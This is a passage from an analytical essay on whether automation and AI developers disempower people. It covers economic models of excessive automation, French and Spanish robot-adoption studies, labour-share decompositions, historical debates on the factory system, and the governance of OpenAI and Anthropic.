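Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas build a more general model of the same trap. In it, a firm that replaces a worker with AI saves the difference between his wage and the cost of the AI. The industry loses what the worker used to spend on its products, minus what he can still spend on them after finding other income. Each of the industry's N firms bears only 1/N of the loss it causes, so a firm automates when its saving is greater than that share.

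If automating saves a firm 3 but reduces sales by 8, split equally among all firms, automation pays only when there are more than 8/3 firms. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 8 and keep its workers. With two firms, each would lose 4 in sales to save 3, so neither would automate. With three, the automating firm's share of the loss falls to about 2.67, so automation pays. More competition therefore makes the problem worse, which is unusual in economics.

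In the ten-firm example, firms automate either all of their work or none of it. In the fuller version of the model, each additional task is harder to automate than the last, so firms may automate only some of their work. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income. With very many firms, the industry then automates twice as much as would maximize its total profit.

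Better AI does not solve this. If AI also produces more than a worker did, each firm automates more to take customers from the others, but when they all do it, the gains in market share cancel out. Retraining helps more, because people who find new jobs keep spending. If their new jobs paid better than their old ones, firms would instead automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have had large and lasting drops in earnings.

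### How far the trap extends

The strong version, in which every firm would be better off if none had automated, requires AI that is only moderately cheaper than people. The numbers in the example could come from a wage of 8, an AI cost of 5, and workers who spent their entire wage on the industry's products and have no income after losing their jobs. If the AI cost 1 instead, each firm would save 7 and the collective loss would shrink from 5 to 1. If displaced workers also recovered a quarter of their income, the lost demand would fall from 8 to 6, and all ten firms would gain by automating together.

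In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative example, workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of the income they lose to automation. If every task is equally easy to automate, automating everything can leave firms jointly worse off than automating nothing only if AI costs more than 65% of the wage. If AI costs 30% of the wage, firms would jointly want a good deal of automation, although competition might still push them to do too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stress that cheaper AI leads firms in more industries to automate, but it also makes owners more likely to benefit when they do. Workers lose either way, so as AI gets cheaper, what was a trap for everyone looks more like a conflict of interest between owners and employees.

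How much layoffs hurt firms' sales also depends on who else buys the products. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and automation is less excessive in an extension that relaxes this assumption. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a much larger change, in which markets increasingly serve the activities of AI systems rather than human preferences. In the layoff model, firms still depend on human customers, and this fails to restrain them only because each firm bears so little of the damage from its layoffs. In the later stages of gradual disempowerment, a laid-off worker's spending would hardly affect any firm's sales, so firms would escape the trap and people would have lost another check on them.

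In other recent models, there is too much automation, or too little human involvement, even though competition does not trap firms into it. In *Inefficient automation* (2025), as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe it, Beraja and Zorzi study displaced workers who cannot borrow enough to get by while they look for new work. Firms ignore this hardship, and a firm with no competitors would too. The reason to restrain automation in that model is to protect workers, whereas in the layoff model restraint would also raise profits.

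*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how public institutions respond to visible crises and neglect slow ones until they can no longer function without AI. In its simulations, human capacity becomes unrecoverable within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on the assumed dynamics and are not forecasts. The simulations do illustrate that an explanation in which no one deliberately takes power need not rely on competition between firms, so evidence against competitive selection would not refute every such explanation.

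None of these models shows that a trap exists today. The layoff model covers identical firms in one industry over one period. Its designers expect a more realistic version to show a larger problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. They also acknowledge that workers are not yet being displaced at the scale and speed the trap requires. They think the sign of a trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs, which would be hard to explain with ordinary theories of cost-cutting technology. Companies' attitudes to rules that bind every firm would be another clue, because a firm in this trap should want such a rule.

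### When competition does not force anyone's hand

Selection changes insurers' average proportion of human workers only if insurers differ in that proportion and the differences are correlated with growth. Otherwise, the covariance in the Price equation is zero, and the growth or failure of firms doesn't change the average. If customers strongly preferred human assessors, the covariance would be positive and competition would protect human work.

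Alchian adds that how common a practice becomes depends on how likely firms are to try it and how well it survives once tried. Competition cannot favour companies without human managers until somebody founds one. Acemoglu and Johnson object that someone chooses the options competition selects from. Their objection therefore applies most strongly at the start, when no firm is yet under pressure from a rival that has adopted the practice.

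High profits also weaken the pressure. A company with few serious competitors can keep employees it does not need, or refuse to give an AI control of its budget, and still make money. Hendrycks's history of web browsers shows how slow selection can be. Microsoft's monopoly helped keep Internet Explorer going, because some websites required it and users could not remove it. Better browsers eventually won, but Microsoft did not retire Internet Explorer until 2022.

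A company's protection from competition may not extend to the person running it. Shareholders can dismiss the head of a very profitable firm if they think it should earn more. An executive has the most freedom when she faces neither strong competitors nor shareholders who can remove her, and competition then explains the least about what she does.

Having few rivals is less reliable protection. In the layoff model, it makes firms more careful because each bears more of the loss it causes. But in the two-firm version of the example, a firm loses only 1 on balance by automating, so it would still automate if it also expected to win more than 1 in business from its competitor. Two companies that each believe the winner will take the whole market may compete more fiercely than ten companies that don't believe this.

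Firms could also agree not to automate. If four of the ten firms in the example promise to keep their workers and the other six automate, each of the four loses 4.8, slightly less than the 5 it would lose if all ten automated. But the other six lose only 1.8 each, and a member that broke its promise would lose 2.6 instead of 4.8. Because each member would gain by breaking the agreement, it will last only if someone can enforce it.

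Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that firms could enforce an agreement to limit automation themselves. One firm cannot easily see how much of its work another has automated, and once a firm has broken its promise and paid for the machines, punishing it will not bring the jobs back. A government is better placed to enforce limits because it can demand payroll and purchasing records. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the harm it does to other firms, which is 7.2 in the example. In this all-or-nothing case, any tax above 2.2 would stop firms from automating. Hendrycks also accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on, though he says it would have to be unprecedented. A tax in one country might only move the automation abroad, so the competing firms' countries would have to act together or tax imports from countries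 that refuse.

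## Do firms automate because they must or because they choose to?

Industrial robots are a good place to look for competitive pressure because economists have traced which firms bought them and what happened to the firms that did not. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. Using a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files, they identified 598 firms that had bought robots. These were about 1% of the firms but employed 20% of the sector's workers.

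The economists compared firms that bought robots with other firms in the same industry and area, adjusting for initial differences in size and productivity. They also measured how much of each firm's business was in industries where robot buyers made a large share of the sales. By this measure, a firm with no robots could still be heavily exposed to its competitors' robots.

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) used a longer record in *Robots and Firms*, an annual survey of around 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 with direct questions about robots. They tracked firms before and after adoption and gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand. The results were very similar in the two countries.

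| | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Output of firms that adopted robots | Value added up about 20% in five years | Output up 20–25% within four years |
| Employment at those firms | Up about 11% | Up about 10% |
| Labour's share at those firms | Down 4.3 points | Down 5–7 points |
| Employment at other firms | Down 2.5% for each 10-point rise in competitors' adoption | Down 10% where robot users made half the industry's sales |

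(Value added is what a firm's output is worth after subtracting the materials and services it bought in. The French figures for adopters count every firm equally, and the gains in output and employment are about half as large if bigger employers count for more.)

Firms that bought robots added jobs, but their competitors lost more. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the average exposure to robots in their sample was associated with a 3.2% fall in an industry's employment, combining a 0.7% gain at the buyers with a 3.9% loss at their competitors. This estimate leaves out any jobs that higher productivity created in other industries. In Spain, firms without robots also became more likely to close as robots spread through their industry.

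Some of the adopters' growth may not have come from robots. A firm that expects a large order has a reason to buy a robot, but it would have grown anyway. The weighting in the Spanish study reduces this problem, but it can only match firms on characteristics the survey recorded. Even so, the losses at competing firms are roughly what we would expect if automation lets some firms undercut others.

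### The firms that needed robots least

A manager who refuses to automate may thus lose business to one who automates. But the firms that automated in France and Spain were not necessarily in danger, and they look like the firms that were least at risk. In France, 13% of firms in the top 1% of their industry by sales bought robots, while hardly any in the bottom fifth did. In Spain, the firms that bought robots were already larger and more productive than other firms.

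Spanish exporters were more likely to adopt robots, and Koch and colleagues suggest this is because they sell enough to make a robot worthwhile. Installing one costs much the same whether it will weld ten thousand parts or a million. Competition could also explain the finding, since even large firms can have large rivals and exporters compete abroad as well as at home. But the sales explanation fits the French pattern too, and it makes early adoption look more like taking an opportunity than escaping a threat.

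The weaker firms had more reason to be afraid and so may have copied the adopters, but the evidence on this is thin. Once Acemoglu and colleagues accounted for whether a firm had bought robots itself, they found that competitors' robots had no detectable effect on its labour share, the part of its earnings paid to workers, although firms without robots shrank. The margin of error is wide, and because the comparison holds a firm's own purchases fixed, we cannot use it to tell how many firms bought robots out of fear.

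So the robot studies give good evidence for one half of the argument from competition, that firms which do not automate lose ground, but rather little for the other half, that firms automate to avoid losing ground.

### Where labour's share went

Workers' share of national income has fallen in many countries in recent decades. Competition would seem to be the main cause if firms that rely on labour lost business to firms that do not, but managers' decisions would seem to matter more if firms everywhere cut workers' share.

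Between 1982 and 2012, the share of value added that American manufacturers paid in wages and salaries fell by about 16 percentage points. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used US census records on individual firms to split this fall into four parts.

| Source of the change | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Change at the average surviving firm | −2.93 |
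| Reallocation among surviving firms | −13.15 |
| Firms that closed | −5.14 |
| New firms | +5.15 |
| Total | −16.07 |

This at first seems to support selection, since reallocation among surviving firms accounts for more than 80% of the total change in labour share. Between 1997 and 2012, the average surviving firm reduced its labour share by less than half a percentage point.

Firms were closing all the time, and those that closed tended to have higher labour shares than the survivors, so their disappearance lowered the average. But new firms also started with high labour shares, probably because they accepted thin profits while building a customer base, and this offset the effect of the closures almost exactly.

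The result for reallocation is harder to interpret, because a firm's labour share is a poor measure of how much of its work people do. In the model that Autor and colleagues use, the labour share equals labour's importance in production divided by the firm's markup, which is its price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. If labour's importance is 0.6, a firm with a markup of 1.2 pays 50% of its value added to workers, and a firm with a markup of 1.5 pays 40%, even if they have identical machines and staff. If customers move from the first firm to the second, the industry's labour share falls even if neither firm automates anything.

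The economists think something close to this happened. In their account, the most productive firms in each industry, the "superstars" of the title, had high markups and took a growing share of sales. The labour share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated, and this held in all six sectors they examined, from retail to finance.

They also doubt that the leading firms grew mainly because the US government enforced competition law less strictly. Europe had similar trends despite acting more aggressively against large firms, and the industries that became more concentrated were also becoming more productive. If they are right, a company can come to dominate its industry without first weakening the competition that restrained it, though this doesn't show what the company will do once it is dominant.

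### When a decision looks like selection

The word "reallocation" is also a little misleading here, because the second row of the table includes changes within firms. The first row counts every surviving firm equally, however small, so anything that large firms do differently from small ones ends up in the second row, including changes within those large firms.

Imagine an industry with ten firms. One of them produces half the industry's value added and the other nine share the rest equally. All ten pay 60% of their value added to workers. Then the large firm automates and cuts its labour share to 40%, while nothing changes at the other nine and no customer moves. The industry's labour share falls by 10 points, from 60% to 50%. The average firm's share falls by only 2 points, from 60% to 58%, because nine of the ten did nothing. The method assigns the remaining 8 points to reallocation, although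 one management made the decision and nobody reallocated anything. (The Price equation avoids this if it weights firms by their initial size, since it then counts the whole 10 points as change inside firms.)

Something similar seems to have happened in French manufacturing, where the labour share fell by 0.93 points between 2010 and 2015. Acemoglu and colleagues applied the same method and found that the average firm's labour share rose, so reallocation again accounted for the entire fall. They could also see which firms had bought robots, and these firms explained about 80% of the reallocation. The robot buyers were large and cut their labour shares after buying robots, but their shares had not been unusually low beforehand. Their size when they made the cuts contributed 2.81 points, compared with only 0.14 from their growth.

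It is unclear whether the American figures would look the same if economists could separate out the firms that automated. The American fall was much larger and lasted much longer, and rising markups may well explain a good deal of it. But the French result is a reason not to treat the American table as proof that markets automate industries without managers playing an active part. In France, at least, the managers of a few hundred firms made choices that mattered a great deal because the firms were so big.

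### How much room firms have

Competition does not quickly remove every firm that falls behind. If it did, the survivors in an industry would all be about equally productive, but productivity varies widely. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured quantities of labour, equipment and materials. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one.

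These productivity gaps close slowly. A plant that is 20% more productive than its industry's average this year will typically still be 12% to 16% more productive next year. More productive firms are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied, but this selection is slow enough that many inefficient firms are in business at any given time.

Some of the productivity gap is probably not real. Productivity here means the part of output that measured inputs cannot explain, which Syverson calls a measure of ignorance. A factory with unusually skilled workers can therefore appear efficient. So can one that charges high prices because it has no local competitor, since economists usually know a factory's revenue but not how many goods it made. But the few studies that count physical goods find even larger differences, because efficient producers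 tend to charge less.

Suppose that keeping human claims assessors raises an insurer's costs by 5%. That is small next to a twofold difference in productivity between firms, but it could put out of business an inefficient insurer that survives only because of a cheap lease and a few loyal customers. One of the most productive insurers could bear the same cost for years. The firms best able to refuse automation are therefore the productive ones, which in France and Spain were the firms that bought the robots.

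Pressure from customers and shareholders also cannot explain differences between plants of the same firm. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted with the US Census Bureau, of how systematically 32,000 American plants were managed. The answers varied widely, and 40% of the variation was between plants of the same firm. Differences in management accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, twice as much as differences in information technology.

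Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that four things influenced how plants were managed, including competition, the skills available to a plant and what it could learn from its neighbours. This also complicates the case for choice, because a manager who has never heard of a better method has not decided against it. A factory can go without robots for twenty years because nobody there knows how to install one. Slack shows that competition leaves firms room to differ, but it is weaker evidence that their managers have considered the alternatives and picked one.

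### What bosses do

A firm that freely chooses to automate may want only to make more goods for less money. The classic argument that employers also wanted power over their workers is about the first factories, and Marglin's *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974) made it most provocatively. *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg, 1988) sets out Marglin's case and weighs it against the historical record.

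Before factories, much British manufacturing ran on the putting-out system. A merchant delivered raw material to families, who spun or wove it at home, and later collected the finished work. The system was cheap to run, but the workers decided when and how hard to work, and some kept part of the material for themselves. Marglin argued that owners gathered workers into factories to end this independence. His evidence was that cottages and early factories often used the same equipment, including hand looms and the spinning jenny, a machine that let one person spin many threads at once. If the equipment was the same, better technology could not be the reason for the factory.

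His argument depends on separating profit from efficiency. Suppose a weaver at home works eight hours a day and makes eight yards of cloth. In a factory, under an overseer, she works twelve hours and makes twelve yards for the same daily pay. She produces no more per hour, so the factory is not more efficient in the engineer's sense, but the owner pays a third less in wages for each yard.

The economic historian David Landes was not persuaded. Landes (1986), *What Do Bosses Really Do?*, opens by asking why, if employers make so much money, workers don't hire the machines and expertise and make it themselves. He accepted that owners wanted more control over the work, but he thought this was not enough to make factories spread. In Berg's account of his view, cottage production was so cheap that only powered machinery could have beaten it, and factories spread when that machinery arrived.

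Landes also defended the division of labour, which Marglin had treated as a way to keep workers dependent. Dividing a job lets an employer pay for skill only where it is needed. Berg quotes an account from the 1760s of button-making in Birmingham, where a man stamped the buttons while a child placed and removed them. The man earned 14 to 18 pence a day and the child one or two, and together they made at least twice as many buttons as the man could alone. Getting the same output from men alone would have cost 28 to 36 pence instead of 15 to 20. An employer could therefore have divided the work to save money, without wanting to dominate the workers.

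Some workers may have stayed employees instead of hiring their own machines because they lacked credit, whether or not their employer contributed anything useful. Berg notes that many home workers were in debt to the merchant who supplied them and could not freely take their work to someone else.

Both men could also be partly right. In the weaver example, the first owner to open a factory may want control over his workers and get it. His costs then fall by a third, and the merchants who still rely on cottages have to supervise their workers too or lose their customers. Competition favors whatever is profitable, and control over workers can be profitable without making production more efficient. An industry could therefore end up with strict discipline in every workshop because one owner chose it and the others had to follow to stay in business.

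### Arkwright's thousand spindles

Berg finds both accounts one-sided. Her best example is the water frame, another spinning machine, which might have ended up in either homes or factories. Richard Arkwright patented it in 1769 as a small machine with a handle. A replica in London's Science Museum spins very well, and families could have used such machines at home, as many in Lancashire used the jenny.

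A historian she quotes thinks one of the partners, probably Arkwright, saw that home spinners would copy the machine in private, making the patent worthless. The partnership therefore licensed the machine only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a mill with water power. By the time Arkwright lost the patent in 1785, nobody thought of using the technique on a smaller scale.

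If this is right, someone did choose the factory to gain control, but he wanted to control imitators, and the effect on spinners was a by-product. The mill owners who bought licences had a much narrower choice, between a thousand spindles and none. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's objection that somebody decides which technologies everyone else will later use to compete. It also suggests looking for deliberate choices first among the companies that sell a technology, then among those that buy it.

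One petition at the time observed that the jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the patent machines mostly in the hands of the rich. Berg shows that the early textile inventions met resistance, although Landes wrote that they met practically none. A mob destroyed the first jenny in 1767. In 1779 rioters attacked ten factories and wrecked the largest, in which Arkwright was a partner. His mill at Cromford was prepared for a siege with cannon and 1,500 small arms.

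She also argues that workers under the same system could be treated very differently depending on how many others were available to do the work. The East Midlands had far too many framework knitters, and the merchants who put out work to them exploited them. The early Lancashire cotton industry also ran on the putting-out system, but workers were scarcer there and had some control over the market and the middlemen. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, where farming customs limited the number of workers, artisan production lasted well into the nineteenth century. Being hard to replace protected these workers, and the argument that AI could disempower people rests on the same premise.

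Berg thinks Marglin missed the more serious threat by concentrating on supervision. A factory still needs the weavers it supervises, and its looms stop if they walk out. If a machine does their work, the factory no longer needs their cooperation. Karl Marx had made this point a century earlier when he called machinery the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes. The fact that machines could suppress strikes does not show that factory owners bought them for that reason.

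Other ways of industrializing existed. Berg cites work by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin on regions where small firms used advanced and adaptable technology, among them the silk weavers of Lyons, the cutlers of Solingen and the hardware makers of Birmingham. These economies were inventive, and some of their tools could run on steam or small electric motors, but they eventually lost to mass production in international competition. So people had real alternatives for a long time, but it was hard for any one region to keep to them once its rivals had chosen mass production.

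### From robots to AI

AI may spread differently from robots. Robots are expensive to install, which favours large firms, but a small firm can rent AI software by the month. If struggling firms can automate as easily as successful ones, more of them may do it out of fear, and more managers could then fairly blame competition than in France or Spain. AI can also do office work, so it may replace people who were hard to replace before. In Spain, among firms of similar size, those with more highly skilled workers were less likely to buy robots, and Koch and colleagues think this is because complex work was harder to automate.

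The effect on staff may differ too. Robot buyers in both countries took on more workers, while Block cut nearly half of its staff. One company can't establish a pattern, and AI may not have caused this cut. A chief executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are disappointing, has a reason to attribute layoffs to AI, because investors may prefer to hear about progress than an admission of error.

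How the work gets done after job cuts would be better evidence of their cause than the company's announcement. If AI has taken over the work, the company should be able to serve as many customers as before with fewer people, and similar companies without the AI should not. If the cause is weak demand, companies that bought no AI will also be laying people off. A company that cut jobs because of what it expected AI to do next year may quietly start hiring again.

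The same comparison would help test executives' stated fear of falling behind, which can be sincere but mistaken. To find out whether companies that hold back really suffer, economists would need to track the competitors of companies that adopt AI, as Acemoglu and colleagues did with robots. This will be harder for AI, because a chatbot subscription leaves no customs record, and a company may pay for one that its employees hardly use.

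Investors can put pressure on firms even when customers don't. When a company's share price jumps after layoffs, as in the case Butterick describes, other executives learn that they may be rewarded for similar cuts whether or not their customers care. An executive who gives in to this pressure may be protecting her job, but she can't claim that her company would otherwise have failed.

### Is an ordinary automating firm an aggrandizer?

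A large manufacturer that buys robots, or a large insurer that replaces some of its assessors with AI, is easy to identify, so it meets the first of the five conditions for an aggrandizer. If it resembles the French and Spanish adopters, it probably meets the last condition too, because a productive firm with a large market share could have waited. A smaller competitor that automates five years later, after losing a tenth of its jobs, has a much stronger case that it had to.

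Whether a firm weakens a check on itself depends on whose power over it we consider, and its own workers are the obvious candidates. In France, the labour share fell at firms that bought robots, and production workers' share of employment fell by 1.6 percentage points. When output per worker rose by 10%, hourly wages rose by only about 1%. Other studies find that wages rise by about 3.5% for the same gain when it comes from something like a new patent. Acemoglu and colleagues expected this, since the robots were doing work that people would otherwise have done.

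But these firms also employed more people than before. Koch and colleagues found no job losses at Spanish adopters for any group of workers, including the low-skilled. Workers at a growing firm are not obviously in a weak position, and a strike that leaves expensive robots idle could be very costly to the owner. People at competing firms clearly lost, but the adopter had no authority over them. So robots probably gave many managers somewhat more discretion over their own workforce, but the evidence for this is indirect.

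The case that automating firms deliberately take power is weakest on motive. The robot studies record purchases, not motives. A desire to cut costs would explain all of their results, and a desire for obedient workers would explain many of them. To tell these motives apart, one could look for firms that paid more for machines than they saved in wages, especially just after a strike. The Spanish finding about skill is mild evidence against a power motive. Robots went mostly to firms whose workers were easy to replace, whereas a firm that wanted to free itself from its most powerful employees would start with those who are hardest to replace. But firms may have wanted to automate skilled work and been unable to, and AI could remove that obstacle.

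An ordinary firm that automates gains very little power over society, even if it gains power over its workforce. A car-parts maker with a hundred robots still has to obey the same laws and satisfy the same customers. If it grows rich enough, it can pay lobbyists to try to change the laws, but that is a separate decision from automating, and most firms that automate are too small to have much influence. The few that come to dominate an industry are more worrying. The share of American employees working for firms with more than 5,000 staff rose from 28% in 1987 to 34% in 2016, according to Autor and colleagues.

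Many firms together can still weaken workers' position in society without any of them meaning to. Koch and colleagues review studies that disagree about how much robots have done this. In the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the proportion of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.37% in the areas affected. In Germany, total employment did not fall, because business services made up for the jobs lost in manufacturing, but workers received a smaller share of total income. A third study, covering 17 countries, found that robots raised wages and had practically no effect on total employment. These results differ so much that it is hard to argue that the machines alone determined what happened to workers, and none of the firms that bought them could decide it either.

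## Who controls the AI developers, and what their leaders say they want

AI developers publish their hopes for society, which firms that buy robots rarely do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promises to try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

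Mechanize, a start-up that builds practice tasks for training AI, is blunter. It says in *How to fully automate software engineering* that its goal is to speed up progress toward "a fully automated economy", although it doubts that most programming jobs will vanish as soon as AI writes most of the code. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, described the hostile reaction when Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced that he was working toward the full automation of all work.

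Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* also argues that nobody can prevent this, because physical limits and economic incentives fix which technologies people develop and in roughly what order. It says that people who resist a technology can only delay it. But if people can delay automation, they can also speed it up, which Mechanize says it wants to do. A few extra years could matter a great deal to a government that needs to replace its tax revenue from wages.

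These statements are good evidence that the developers intend to automate work, or at least to make automation possible. OpenAI could in principle build a system that outperforms people without anyone using it to replace them, but the money would come from replacing them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates how much in a footnote to his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He values all labour at $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied a quarter of that labour, at a fifth of what people cost, would earn 0.25 × 0.2 × $60 trillion, or $3 trillion a year.

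Amodei also thinks developers have some influence over what their customers do with AI. A business can use it to do the same work with fewer people or to do more with the same people, and Anthropic says it tries to encourage the second. Amodei expects the market to produce both eventually, and says any competitive AI company will have to serve some of both.

A company can intend to automate work without intending to disempower people. If AI did most of the world's work and people kept all their political influence, OpenAI would have achieved what its charter describes, and its leaders would have no reason to be disappointed.

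They may still foresee the loss of influence, as Amodei does. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks democracy depends on the economy needing the population, and he worries that people are already starting to lose that leverage. By his own account, disempowerment is a foreseen side effect of what his industry is doing, though unlike the chairman in Knobe's story, he says he minds the side effect.

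A company that wanted to escape control would be unlikely to say so in its charter, so it is more useful to look at who can overrule these companies' leaders and what happened when someone tried.

### OpenAI's board, its staff and its founders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2017 its founders thought they needed more money than donors would give, and they discussed setting up a company. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main donor, negotiated for control of the company. In a memo quoted in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk they objected to a structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to. They also told Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that they did not understand why he wanted that title so much.

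The talks failed because Musk's co-founders would not agree. No court or regulator was involved. Musk left the board in 2018. OpenAI's leaders had therefore discussed the danger of one person controlling AGI years before they had much to sell.

In April 2018, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described OpenAI in written testimony to Congress as a non-profit research company (Clark, 2018). In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors could profit from OpenAI's growth up to a cap, but they gained no legal power to direct the company, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* presented this "capped-profit" model as the source of its commitment to safety.

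In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days, Altman was set to return as chief executive, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were set to leave the board.

The rules had not changed, and the board could still dismiss a chief executive, but any future director would remember how the last attempt had ended. Altman benefited much as a president does when hostile judges resign. It is less clear that he aimed to weaken the board as an institution, because anyone who thought his dismissal unfair would have wanted different directors.

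The staff won because OpenAI could not replace them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for workers restrains whoever is in charge. Here it restrained the board and protected the chief executive, whom many employees supported and whose departure might have lowered the value of their shares. But the same employees could one day oppose an executive, and they would have less power if AI could do their jobs.

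### The restructuring and the lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the operating company. The company would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would keep shares in it and run charitable projects. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have objected. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

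OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that October, which turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, although at first nearly the same people sat on both boards.

Laebens counts failed attempts. By that standard, the plan OpenAI abandoned is stronger evidence against the company than the one it carried out. The episode also shows the value of a check outside the company, because OpenAI's staff could pressure their own board by threatening to leave but had no such leverage over two state attorneys general.

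Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI replied that he was trying to sabotage a competitor to xAI, the AI developer he had founded in 2023.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years for the charity claim and two for unjust enrichment. He said that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jury did not accept this. The judge adopted the jury's findings. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the verdict form instructed jurors to skip the remaining questions once they found a claim out of time. They therefore never decided whether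 OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

Musk has said he will appeal. According to Mondaq's account from the months after the trial, he had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal, but the court had not yet issued it. The judge had appointed a mediator, and the rest of the case was continuing.

That part of the case has had less attention but bears more directly on whether OpenAI is an aggrandizer. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding its rivals and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. A company that stops rivals from raising money weakens a check on itself, unlike one that merely changes its legal form. The judge expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but wanted fuller arguments before ruling.

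### Who can outvote the founders

Anthropic described how it is controlled in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale. It has five classes of share, and Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one is for sale. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes who gets which class.

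| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote a share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board |

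The trust dates from 2023. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to know about subjects such as AI safety and national security. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it can replace the directors who have that power. The founders have enough votes to decide who fills the other board seats, so public investors could not elect any director against the founders' wishes.

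Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority of the seven decides, four of them can settle any general shareholder vote, but Amodei cannot do so alone. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes because he holds shares with ten votes each, which give him most of the votes although he owns a much smaller part of the company. Musk also controls SpaceX, which now includes xAI, and neither he nor Zuckerberg answers to a body like the trust.

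The trust's power in a crisis is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, a trust that tried to force out a popular chief executive could lose much as OpenAI's board did, except that the employees could vote instead of threatening to resign. It would have a better chance against an executive who had lost the staff's support.

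The trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. Once most have left, their special share disappears and directors start serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, though he thinks it looks more like a body concerned with good governance than one devoted to AI safety.

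These arrangements weaken shareholders' usual influence. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warns investors that the founders' interests may differ from theirs and that the structure could make directors harder to remove. But shareholders mostly press companies for profit, so shielding executives from them could leave more room for caution. Anthropic also warns that its public purpose might lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities. Whether the public is safer depends on how the founders use that freedom, and outsiders have little means of correcting them.

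This freedom also makes it harder for them to blame the market, because neither Zuckerberg nor Anthropic's founders as a group can say that shareholders would have replaced them for holding back. They do still face financial pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. A company with commitments that large has to keep its sales growing, although its leaders chose to make them.

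### What the leaders say about their own power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists the groups he fears could use AI to seize power, in descending order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted his admission that it was "somewhat awkward" to say this as the head of an AI company. He points out that AI companies control data centres, know best how to use their models and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people, whom they could brainwash. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so building much of what an AI autocracy needs would be illegal for them, or at least look very suspicious.

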